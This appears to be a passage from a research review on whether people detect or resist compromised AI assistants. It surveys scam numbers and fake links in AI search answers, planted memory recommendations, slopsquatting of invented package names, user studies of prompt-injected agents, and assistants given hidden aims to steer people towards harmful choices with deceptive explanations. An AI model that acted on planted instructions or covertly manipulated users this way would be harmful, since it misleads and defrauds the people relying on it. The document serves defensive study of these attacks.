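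*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a similar fraud against Marcia Hannon, who was trying to change flights for a group of six elderly travellers. The phone number on their tickets was disconnected, and she had waited over an hour for the airline's online chat. She called a number that Google displayed, though it is unclear from the article whether it appeared in an AI answer or an ordinary search result. The person who answered emailed her a form with the airline's logo, which she signed to authorise a payment. American Express blocked the resulting $4,500 charge even though she had approved it. The search put Hannon in contact with the scammer, but the rest of the fraud was ordinary phishing.

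Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, regularly works with travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling false phone numbers that Google recommended. Globes reports that Lasker and his colleagues detected active campaigns impersonating 374 brands, including airlines and banks. When the researchers reported the problem, Google replied that its vulnerability reward programme did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation also makes the fraud harder to investigate, since a victim may not be able to get the same answer again.

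### Fake login pages and shops

In June 2026, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the online services of major banks and shops. Of 2,905 responses, 1.7% contained a malicious link. One Copilot answer listed a fake Wells Fargo login page first, and another AI search recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the retailer Kohl's.

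These were real attackers' pages, but Netcraft ran the searches itself and did not count victims. The 1.7% is the share of responses in which attackers' material reached the user, so it is the product of the first two steps in the chain. How often users comply remains unknown. Each response contained about seven links, and 0.28% of all links were malicious, so a user who followed one at random would reach a malicious page about once in 360 searches. The risk would be higher if users tended to follow the first link and attackers got their pages listed there.

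Netcraft's 2025 research found that 34% of the websites in AI answers did not belong to the brand the user asked about. Most of the danger then came from unused addresses that an attacker could have claimed. The 2026 figure is much smaller, but it counts pages that attackers already controlled.

### Planted recommendations and a false ranking

Companies have also tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many websites offer a button that sends a page to the reader's assistant for a summary. On these companies' sites, the button also sent an instruction to remember the company favourably. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups.

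The attempts were real, but Microsoft did not measure any harm. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and some techniques that had worked in Copilot no longer did. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation. Still, someone who buys a slightly worse product because of a successful attempt may never find out that the advice was biased.

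Influencing an AI answer can take little effort. In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a journalist describes publishing a page on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. The claim harmed nobody, and the page had little or no competition because the question was so obscure. A false claim about a well-documented subject would presumably be harder to spread this way, but many practical questions, such as which small local firm to hire, also have few good sources.

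### Software packages that models invent

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who predicts the name of one of these nonexistent packages can register it and publish malicious code under it, without having to influence the assistant. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

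In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 200,000 programming requests. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of responses named at least one package that didn't exist. Invented names accounted for 3.6% to 5.0% of all the packages mentioned, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. All five models invented 104 names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' assistants.

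Within six months, people had registered real packages under about 1% of the invented names. At these rates, 100,000 requests would produce roughly 2,700 responses with an invented package, and about 27 of those would name a package that somebody had since registered. This is a rough estimate, because some names come up far more often than others and attackers would prefer the common ones. The registered packages would not necessarily be attacks, since people can register a name for innocent reasons.

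Churilov had also accidentally left a list of invented names public for six months. People registered those names no faster than unpublished ones, so there was no sign of attackers rushing to use the list. But at least 23 of the names that models suggested had already hosted malware, and someone registered another with malware after the tests.

Criminals used this method in PhantomRaven, a malware campaign that included package names chosen to match models' mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. It is hard to tell how many people who installed such a package got its name from an assistant.

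Other cases were harmless tests. The security company Aikido reports that coding agents were trying to install a package called react-codeshift, a name that a model had apparently made by combining the names of two real packages. One of the company's researchers registered it in January 2026, before an attacker could. In another test, a researcher registered a harmless package under an invented name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects, where people who had never asked an AI could follow it.

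Checking that a package exists protects programmers only until an attacker registers a malicious package under that name. To catch it, the programmer or a security tool would have to examine who published the package and what its code does, which takes much more work than confirming that it exists.

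## Do users notice when their assistant has been compromised?

Users seldom notice that their assistant has been compromised, even when a warning interrupts their work. In the largest experiment on the question, people reported something odd in 8.6% to 25% of tasks, depending on the warning they saw. That experiment didn't measure whether people did what the attacker wanted. Smaller studies did measure this, and some participants followed advice they already doubted.

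### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were unusually well prepared. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, 39% had IT or technical jobs, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. About three-quarters were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output.

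Each person completed three of nine simulated work tasks with an AI agent. The tasks included choosing the best job candidate, writing a medical report, answering email and comparing ways to travel. The workspace was realistic, with a working email program and a complete code repository. Every task contained an attack. Five corrupted material the agent read, three corrupted its memory and one corrupted a tool. The results ranged from a poor cover letter to a skewed diagnosis or a leak of private information.

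The researchers gave each participant one of three warnings. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Another saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response. When the agent produced suspicious output, the third group had to acknowledge a dialog box before continuing. Participants then answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

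| Warning | All participants | Technical experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Fewer people could correctly describe what had gone wrong (2.7% of those given the disclaimer and 17.2% of those given the alert). The disclaimer did so little partly because only 24% of the people given it noticed it.

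Li and colleagues present these figures as percentages of participants, but they are probably percentages of tasks. According to the tables, the disclaimer group had 183 people, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of the group's 549 tasks does. The other rates match 36 and 45 out of 180 tasks each, and the total, 128 of 909, matches the overall rate of 14.1%. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack, which is still low but much better than 8.6% suggests.

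The group sizes are also inconsistent, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. Only the sizes in the tables fit all the published percentages. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings is too large to be sampling error, but the gap between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks out of 180 and could easily be chance.

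### Experts and alerts

Technical experts were less likely than other people to notice that the agent was compromised under all three warnings, which Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". In the two coding tasks, none of the experts noticed when the agent recommended a malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. When it misjudged a job candidate's code, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of the others noticed. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent is working honestly.

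The evidence for a paradox is weak. Across all three warnings, the percentages imply that experts noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and other people in 84 of 552 (15.2%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and Li and colleagues report no significance test for it. The pattern is clearer for education. The noticing rate was 4.6% for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 10.7% for everyone else (p = 0.003). There is no sign that expertise protected people, but it is too early to say it made them more vulnerable.

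The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The share of users who noticed the compromise was 9.8% with the disclaimer and 50% with the alert in the web-search task, and 6.3% and 40% in the cover-letter task. The increase was smaller in the travel task, from 7.9% to 15%, and in the email task, from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of checking. A person can check a letter or a search result at a glance, but has to work through several details to check a travel comparison or an email exchange.

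That explanation fits the older research on automation bias, but this experiment is a poor test of it. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 50% means ten people and 15% means three. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 27% to 73% and 3% to 38%. The tasks also contained different attacks, some of which may have been easier to see.

People who missed an attack despite seeing the reminder or the alert often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was well guarded. If this happens at work, a warning that fails to help someone notice one attack could make the next one easier.

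People who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 versus 3.96 out of 5), but confidence in their own ability to spot problems made no difference. Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to noticing. People noticed something in 23% of the tasks where they gave the output a low trust rating and in 7% of the other tasks. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and anyone who had seen something odd would report less trust, so this doesn't show that distrust made them more observant.

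### How far the noticing rates can be trusted

The 91.4% figure doesn't measure how many people complied, because noticing an attack and going along with it are separate things. Someone who overlooks a manipulated ranking may still choose a different candidate after reading the CVs, and someone who senses a problem may submit the work anyway. In the email task, the agent sent the private information itself, so the attack didn't need the user's agreement.

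No group worked with an uncompromised agent, so there is no way to count false alarms or to tell better detection from greater suspicion. If people who saw the alert had reported something odd in 5% of attack-free tasks, their d′, which measures how well people distinguish tasks with attacks from tasks without them, would be 0.97. At 20%, d′ would be only 0.17, and most of the apparent vigilance would be general suspicion.

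The rise in correct identifications is some evidence that the alert did more than make people generally suspicious, since a vaguely suspicious person would have trouble describing the attack. But the alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so people knew where to look. A real product would have to detect the attack before it could show such an alert. Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

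The experiment also can't measure the source effect, because no group received the same manipulated content from a colleague or a website.

The questionnaire may also have made participants suspicious. In the sample Li and colleagues published, one question asks whether the participant noticed anything, and a later one reveals that the task contained manipulated content. If participants filled it in after each task, they had good reason to be suspicious during the next one, and the noticing rates would be too high for people who suspect nothing.

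The order of the questions also weakens the claim that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious (4.33 out of 5) but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. In the sample questionnaire, however, participants rate severity only after being told about the manipulation. If the study used that order, the ratings are weak evidence of how much risk people saw while working.

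### Following advice they doubted

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recorded people's actions as well as their opinions. The 15 participants, none of them security professionals, were told they were testing a chatbot that an employer had provided to help new staff set up a laptop. They chose a password and configured the firewall, antivirus software, drive encryption and screen lock on a real copy of Windows. They couldn't use the internet, so the chatbot was their only source of help.

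The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a very short password or turning off the screen lock. They rotated the tasks so that each was paired with both versions.

Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks. Lit and colleagues also state that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks. By either count, participants followed it in more than half of the tasks, and nobody recognised that the chatbot had been compromised.

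Many participants sensed that something was wrong. The researchers classified participants as distrusting the bad chatbot in 17 of 28 task ratings (61%) and the good one in 8 of 42 (19%). The second figure is a rough false-alarm rate, which Li's experiment lacks. It is probably too high, because five of the eight cases came from the screen-lock task, in which the "good" chatbot sometimes suggested leaving the laptop unlocked for half an hour or more. The classification also depends partly on behaviour, because the researchers used comments and actions to classify participants who gave middling trust ratings.

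Participants mainly became suspicious when advice clashed with something they already knew. Most could see the risk of leaving a laptop full of customer details unlocked, and most distrusted the advice to disable the lock. The advice to run several antivirus programs at once was more convincing because extra layers of protection sound sensible. Only people who had learned otherwise objected to it. Participants also became suspicious when the chatbot gave no reasons for its advice or gave wrong directions to a button or menu.

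Correct directions had the opposite effect. One participant thought the screen-lock advice was wrong but trusted the chatbot more afterwards, apparently because it had led him to the right setting. People can easily check directions by looking for the button, and they seem to have treated the directions as a test of the advice. An attacker could exploit this by giving accurate directions for carrying out harmful advice.

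Some participants doubted the advice but followed it anyway because they didn't know the right answer and couldn't look it up. One who had never configured a firewall carried out the instructions while admitting, "I have little confidence in their correctness." Another distrusted the password advice because the chatbot gave no good reason for it, but still followed it and made a password from the names of a person and a pet.

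The setting probably increased compliance. The instructions told participants to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice, and researchers were observing them. One participant said he trusted the chatbot because he had been told to use it. A new employee might feel much the same, but could usually search the web or ask a colleague. The study had only 15 participants and always presented the bad chatbot last, so it is better evidence of how people come to follow advice they doubt than of how often they do.

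### Assistants with hidden aims

Other experiments compared an assistant given a harmful aim with an honest one. They resemble Anthropic's trial of an agent with randomly assigned preferences, except that in these experiments some options were worse than others. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which advisers steered people towards worse purchases and worse ways of handling personal problems.

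All the advisers were versions of GPT-4o. One was neutral, a second had a hidden aim to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. Each participant discussed three scenarios with one randomly chosen adviser. The researchers counted a harmful shift when a person's top-rated option changed from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

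| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift, financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Harmful shift, emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned signs of influence, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of influence, emotional | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both areas. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages, was between 0.64 and 0.68, a medium to large effect. The abstract gives different figures for financial decisions (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden aim), which would reduce that gap from 33 points to about 26. The neutral group is needed as a baseline because more than a quarter of its financial decisions also shifted in a harmful direction.

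The last two rows of the table come from open-ended comments, as nobody asked participants directly whether the assistant had an ulterior motive. In all, 23 of the 154 people with a manipulative assistant (15%) mentioned signs of influence, compared with one of the 79 people with a neutral assistant. Others may have been suspicious without writing it down, so 15% is a minimum. False alarms were rare, which suggests that the people who commented had noticed real signs of influence.

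Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase harmful shifts in people's choices. In financial decisions, more people mentioned signs of influence when the assistant had the list, but the difference was not statistically significant. An attacker may therefore do just as well with a friendly assistant that recommends the wrong thing without these tactics, and users may find it harder to spot. But all the choices were hypothetical, and people might look more carefully before spending their own money.

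Software that looks for manipulative tactics may also miss manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss everyday questions with an assistant that had a harmful aim, a benign one or none. Scores from four existing automated methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models asked to predict the change directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Self-reported beliefs are noisy, which limits how well any method can do, but a filter that flags flattery and urgency could still miss a conversation that changes someone's mind.

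### What happens when people are told

If people complied only because they hadn't noticed the manipulation, revealing it should stop them from complying. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who sought advice on a topic such as managing money. Every participant talked to the same assistant, which tried to move them towards a harmful belief without revealing its aim. For 238 of them, a notice appeared after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each manipulative reply, and participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it.

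People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with them moved 3.3 points, a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). This is much better evidence than a rise in reported noticing, because it measures the belief the assistant was trying to change. Still, people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulative may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

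The warning labels changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their plans to follow its advice. Belief in its good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.84), but people's intention to act on some of the advice fell less (d = 0.52). People offered no resistance in 40.5% of the messages that Smith and colleagues analysed from the group with labels, and they challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6%. They were far more likely to dispute a particular claim or ask for more specific advice.

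These results show what accurate disclosure can do, but no product could currently provide it. The labels came from the assistant's own plan, which a real attacker would not share. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The experiment also had no honest assistant, so it could not test whether the same warnings would make people reject honest advice too. If they did, the warnings would protect people but make the assistant less useful.

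*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compares models that have a covert goal with static information cards, in nine studies with 10,101 participants. This comparison measures the whole effect of talking to such a model, but part of that effect could come from having a conversation at all. Sabour's neutral assistant is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the covert goal, because it also involves a conversation.

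### From noticing to refusing

People are poor at detecting a compromised assistant. They tend to notice bad advice when it contradicts something they know or when they can check it quickly, but even then they usually suspect an ordinary mistake rather than an attack. An attacker familiar with the user can avoid both conditions.

The evidence on compliance is weaker. Participants often followed harmful advice in both Lit's and Sabour's experiments, but Lit's was very small and Sabour's used hypothetical choices, so neither gives a compliance rate that an organisation could apply to its own staff.

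Getting more users to notice attacks may also reduce compliance less than one would expect. Suppose that 70% of people who miss an attack comply with it, as do 40% of those who notice something odd. These rates are invented, because no large experiment has measured compliance with a compromised agent separately for people who notice a problem and people who don't. If a warning raises noticing from 9% to 25%, overall compliance falls only from 67% to 63%. Even if everyone who noticed refused, it would fall only from 64% to 53%.

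## Do explanations reduce harmful compliance?

Explanations reduce harmful compliance when they make it easier to check an answer than to work it out alone. Many explanations don't do this, and a fluent one can make people more willing to accept a mistake. Explanations protect people least when an attacker controls both the explanation and the advice.

The argument for explanations is that they give users something to examine besides the recommendation itself, and a reason that makes no sense should prompt a second look. Explanations would then help people reject bad advice without making them suspicious of good advice. In signal detection terms, they would raise d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad.

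### The early findings

Early experiments seemed to support this hope, because people often made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the earlier studies it reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one study, people telling real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

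Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law-school admission test. Those with the AI's help all saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

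Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the score alone and 88% with the score and highlighted words. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. People seldom made most of these mistakes themselves, and participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have come to rely on the AI less. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews and seven on the 20 law-school questions, so a few unusual items could have changed these results. The experiment also can't show whether explanations are better than advice alone,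 since everyone who had the AI's help saw a confidence score.

### Mazes and the effort of checking

By 2022, many experiments had found that explanations left over-reliance on AI unchanged or made it worse, which led some researchers to consider this unavoidable. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in those experiments took too much effort to check. Someone who has to read a passage to answer a question saves little effort by reading a second passage about the AI's answer. They may as well answer the question alone, or accept the AI's answer without checking it.

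Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

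In the first study, the researchers varied how much effort the maze took to solve by changing its size. In the second, they made the explanation harder to check by replacing the line with written directions, such as "left, left, up", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. In the third, they made mistakes more obvious by having the line either stop at a wall instead of crossing it or turn blue after crossing it.

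| Explanation | Compared with | Maze size | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted line | Suggestion only | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted line | Suggestion only | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted line | Suggestion only | 50 × 50 | Fewer |
| Written directions | Suggestion only | All three | No clear difference |
| Highlighted line | Written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fewer |
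| Line that turned blue | Suggestion only | 50 × 50 | None |

In a small maze, people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the line showing the AI's suggested route. In the largest maze, finding the exit was slow, but people could check the line by following it and looking for a crossed wall. Written directions contained the same information but were so tedious to check that they did no better than a suggestion with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the line to help in the medium mazes, but it didn't, so an explanation may need to save a lot of effort to help.

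Another study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They would give up about 17 more credits for the highlighted line in a medium maze than in a small one, and in medium mazes about 19 more for the line than for written directions. People were willing to give up more credits for explanations that saved them more effort, as the rule for when checking is worthwhile would predict.

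The result for the blue line is striking, but it comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. The researchers also recruited this group separately and compared it with participants from the earlier studies.

More importantly, explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze. Any route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall, so even someone trying to deceive the user couldn't hide the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their explanations "perfect" and say that real AI systems don't provide such ideal ones. A false medical or financial explanation, by contrast, can be consistent with everything the user can see.

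### Explanations that permit a check

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) proposed a general rule that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

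In the other, an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is genuine, and may be the real reason for the AI's answer, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words can persuade a reader who stops there. To check the answer, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

The film example also shows why verifiability differs from faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it gives the AI's real reasons. Faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model, but Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less for a single decision, because a faithful account of bad reasoning can still sound plausible. A justification made up afterwards can still help if it lets the user confirm the answer. Users of a compromised assistant usually can't tell whether its explanation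 is faithful, but they can sometimes check whether its answer is right.

Fok and Weld compared their rule with the results of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in five of the tasks allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without the explanation. This pattern fits the rule perfectly, but it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because Fok and Weld made their judgements when the studies' results were already public.

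An example in their paper shows how much protection verification could give. Avery answers 80% of questions correctly without help. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let Avery always tell whether it is right. Avery accepts the correct answers and works out the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If an attacker made all of the AI's answers wrong, Avery's accuracy would fall only to 80%. But if half of the false explanations passed Avery's check, it would fall to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

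Whether an explanation lets people verify an AI's answer also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three usable exits and an AI recommends the nearest. Drawing a route to that exit proves that the route exists, but not that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit to verify the recommendation. Similarly, accurate evidence in favour of a recommended supplier doesn't show that the alternatives are worse. The agent in Anthropic's trial gave honest arguments for whichever method a coin flip had chosen, so an analyst could have checked every argument and still received one-sided advice.

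*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a somewhat broader account, in which an explanation can help without proving the answer if it gives people useful information they would otherwise miss. It reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, all three types of explanation made people better at detecting deceptive text. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little they couldn't already see. However, the benefit depends on an honest choice of what to point out, which an attacker would not make.

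### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain almost any answer in fluent prose. These explanations are usually more like the written directions than the highlighted line, because the reader has to work through them and compare them with the facts.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered once after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both times. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. The explanation did not help people recover from wrong advice, although some may already have made up their minds when they saw the prediction.

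Making explanations more convincing doesn't seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 24 of 80 people (30%) were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its predictions. The proportion was about the same with neutral explanations, but lower in the two groups that saw explanations designed to persuade. This was an exploratory comparison, so it is suggestive at most.

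Sources and visible contradictions look more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and helped people rely on right ones, though it warns that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. People also used inconsistencies in an explanation to recognise unreliable answers. Both results fit Fok and Weld's rule, because a source gives readers somewhere to check, and readers who don't know the subject can still see that two contradictory statements can't both be true.

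The most detailed evidence about professionals comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

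| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Where the last column gives two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation.

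Radiologists were most accurate when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this conclusion, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning as with the short answer. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step.

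The radiologists' advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct. But on the cases where all three forms of output were equally right or wrong, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the reasoning (94.0%) and the short answer (89.6%). The reasoning may therefore help doctors use good advice without protecting them from bad advice. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each form, so the evidence on bad advice is limited.

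Radiologists did worse with the list of five diagnoses, following most of its wrong first choices. Doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon, but here the list may have discouraged them from thinking of others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a longer list seems more complete. An assistant could exploit this by offering several options and leaving out the right one.

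Berger and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people in 16 experimental conditions where an AI explained its advice. In 11 of the 16, combining independent judgements from people and the AI, with people breaking ties, was more accurate than showing people the explained advice. The conditions where combining judgements did worse came from the task of detecting fake hotel reviews, at which people alone were barely better than chance. The comparison suggests that explanations often fail to make up for what people lose by seeing the AI's answer before forming their own, though it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

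### When the attacker writes the explanation

In most of these experiments, the AI's errors were not meant to deceive. A compromised assistant, however, can write an explanation solely to make a wrong answer believable. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much such explanations add to the effect of a wrong answer alone.

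In the experiment, 589 participants rated how true various statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could change their ratings. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation by the language model GPT-3. The AI was sometimes deceptive, calling a false statement true or a true one false. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, as a competent attacker might.

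A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, or a little over 40% in each case.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their beliefs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it matters less for security than the comparison with bare labels.

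People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less effective when their reasons didn't support their conclusion. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and people need outside knowledge to check the premise. GPT-3 was also much weaker than current models, which would presumably make fewer logical errors. The experiment measured beliefs, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on them.

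Fan and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3.3, and a wider range of subjects. Among people who said they relied on the explanation, trust was almost equal for right and wrong answers overall, but the difference varied widely by task. Across all participants, average trust on easy questions was 3.69 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. In biology and medicine, average trust was 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones, while in mathematics and logic it was 3.95 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones.

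People could apparently detect a misleading explanation when they could work out the answer themselves, but had much more trouble when they had to take facts on trust. Those who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76, but they made at most a quarter of the ratings.

In Fan's study, the misleading explanations that people trusted most resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and supporting citations or statistics. Explanations that used flattery or emotional appeals generally earned less trust. But flattery was associated with successful persuasion in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, so its effect may depend on the setting. Fan's study had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added.

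### Evidence the attacker doesn't control

The results for citations are compatible with the finding that sources reduce over-reliance, because a citation's effect depends on how the reader uses it. Readers who open the source can check the answer against it, but those who only notice the citation take it as a sign of authority, which an attacker can easily fake.

Even opening the source isn't enough if the attacker controls it, as with the false phone numbers that scammers planted on real government websites. If the assistant is compromised, following its link could itself be the harmful act. Useful sources are ones that the user can reach without the assistant's help and that the attacker can't alter, such as a signed contract in the company's files or the phone number printed on a bank card.

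In Sotiropoulos's example of a supplier payment, the assistant said it had verified the policy requirements, which gave the employee nothing to check. A more useful explanation would show the payment's account number beside the one in the company's records. Ordinary software would fetch the record directly so that the assistant couldn't change it. The employee could then easily see a mismatch. If the attacker has also changed the payment records, the employee needs another source, such as a call to a known contact at the supplier.

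Breaking an explanation into separate claims may also help, based on an experiment that used language models as the users. Liu and Gao had a model check each of a code analyser's claims against the code in a separate step, and its accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 percentage points. A second model showed a smaller gain that was not significant, and telling models to be sceptical did not work reliably.

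Explanations offer little protection against omission errors. A highlighted route can help a user notice a wrong exit, but when an assistant leaves out a safety warning, the user has no claim to check. To catch the omission, the user would need another source that lists what the answer should contain.

None of these experiments tested whether people refuse a compromised assistant's advice more often when they have evidence the attacker can't alter. The maze studies give good reason to expect that they would, provided the evidence is conclusive and easy to use. If checking means comparing three documents line by line, many people will probably accept the explanation instead.

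## Do uncertainty displays, warnings or forced reflection reduce harmful compliance?

Uncertainty displays, warnings about mistakes, and forced reflection before accepting an answer have each reduced reliance on wrong answers in some experiments, though often by making people less willing to accept any answer. They work less well against attacks than against ordinary mistakes, because many depend on a signal that the attacker can control or that doesn't change when someone compromises the assistant.

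### Percentages and labels

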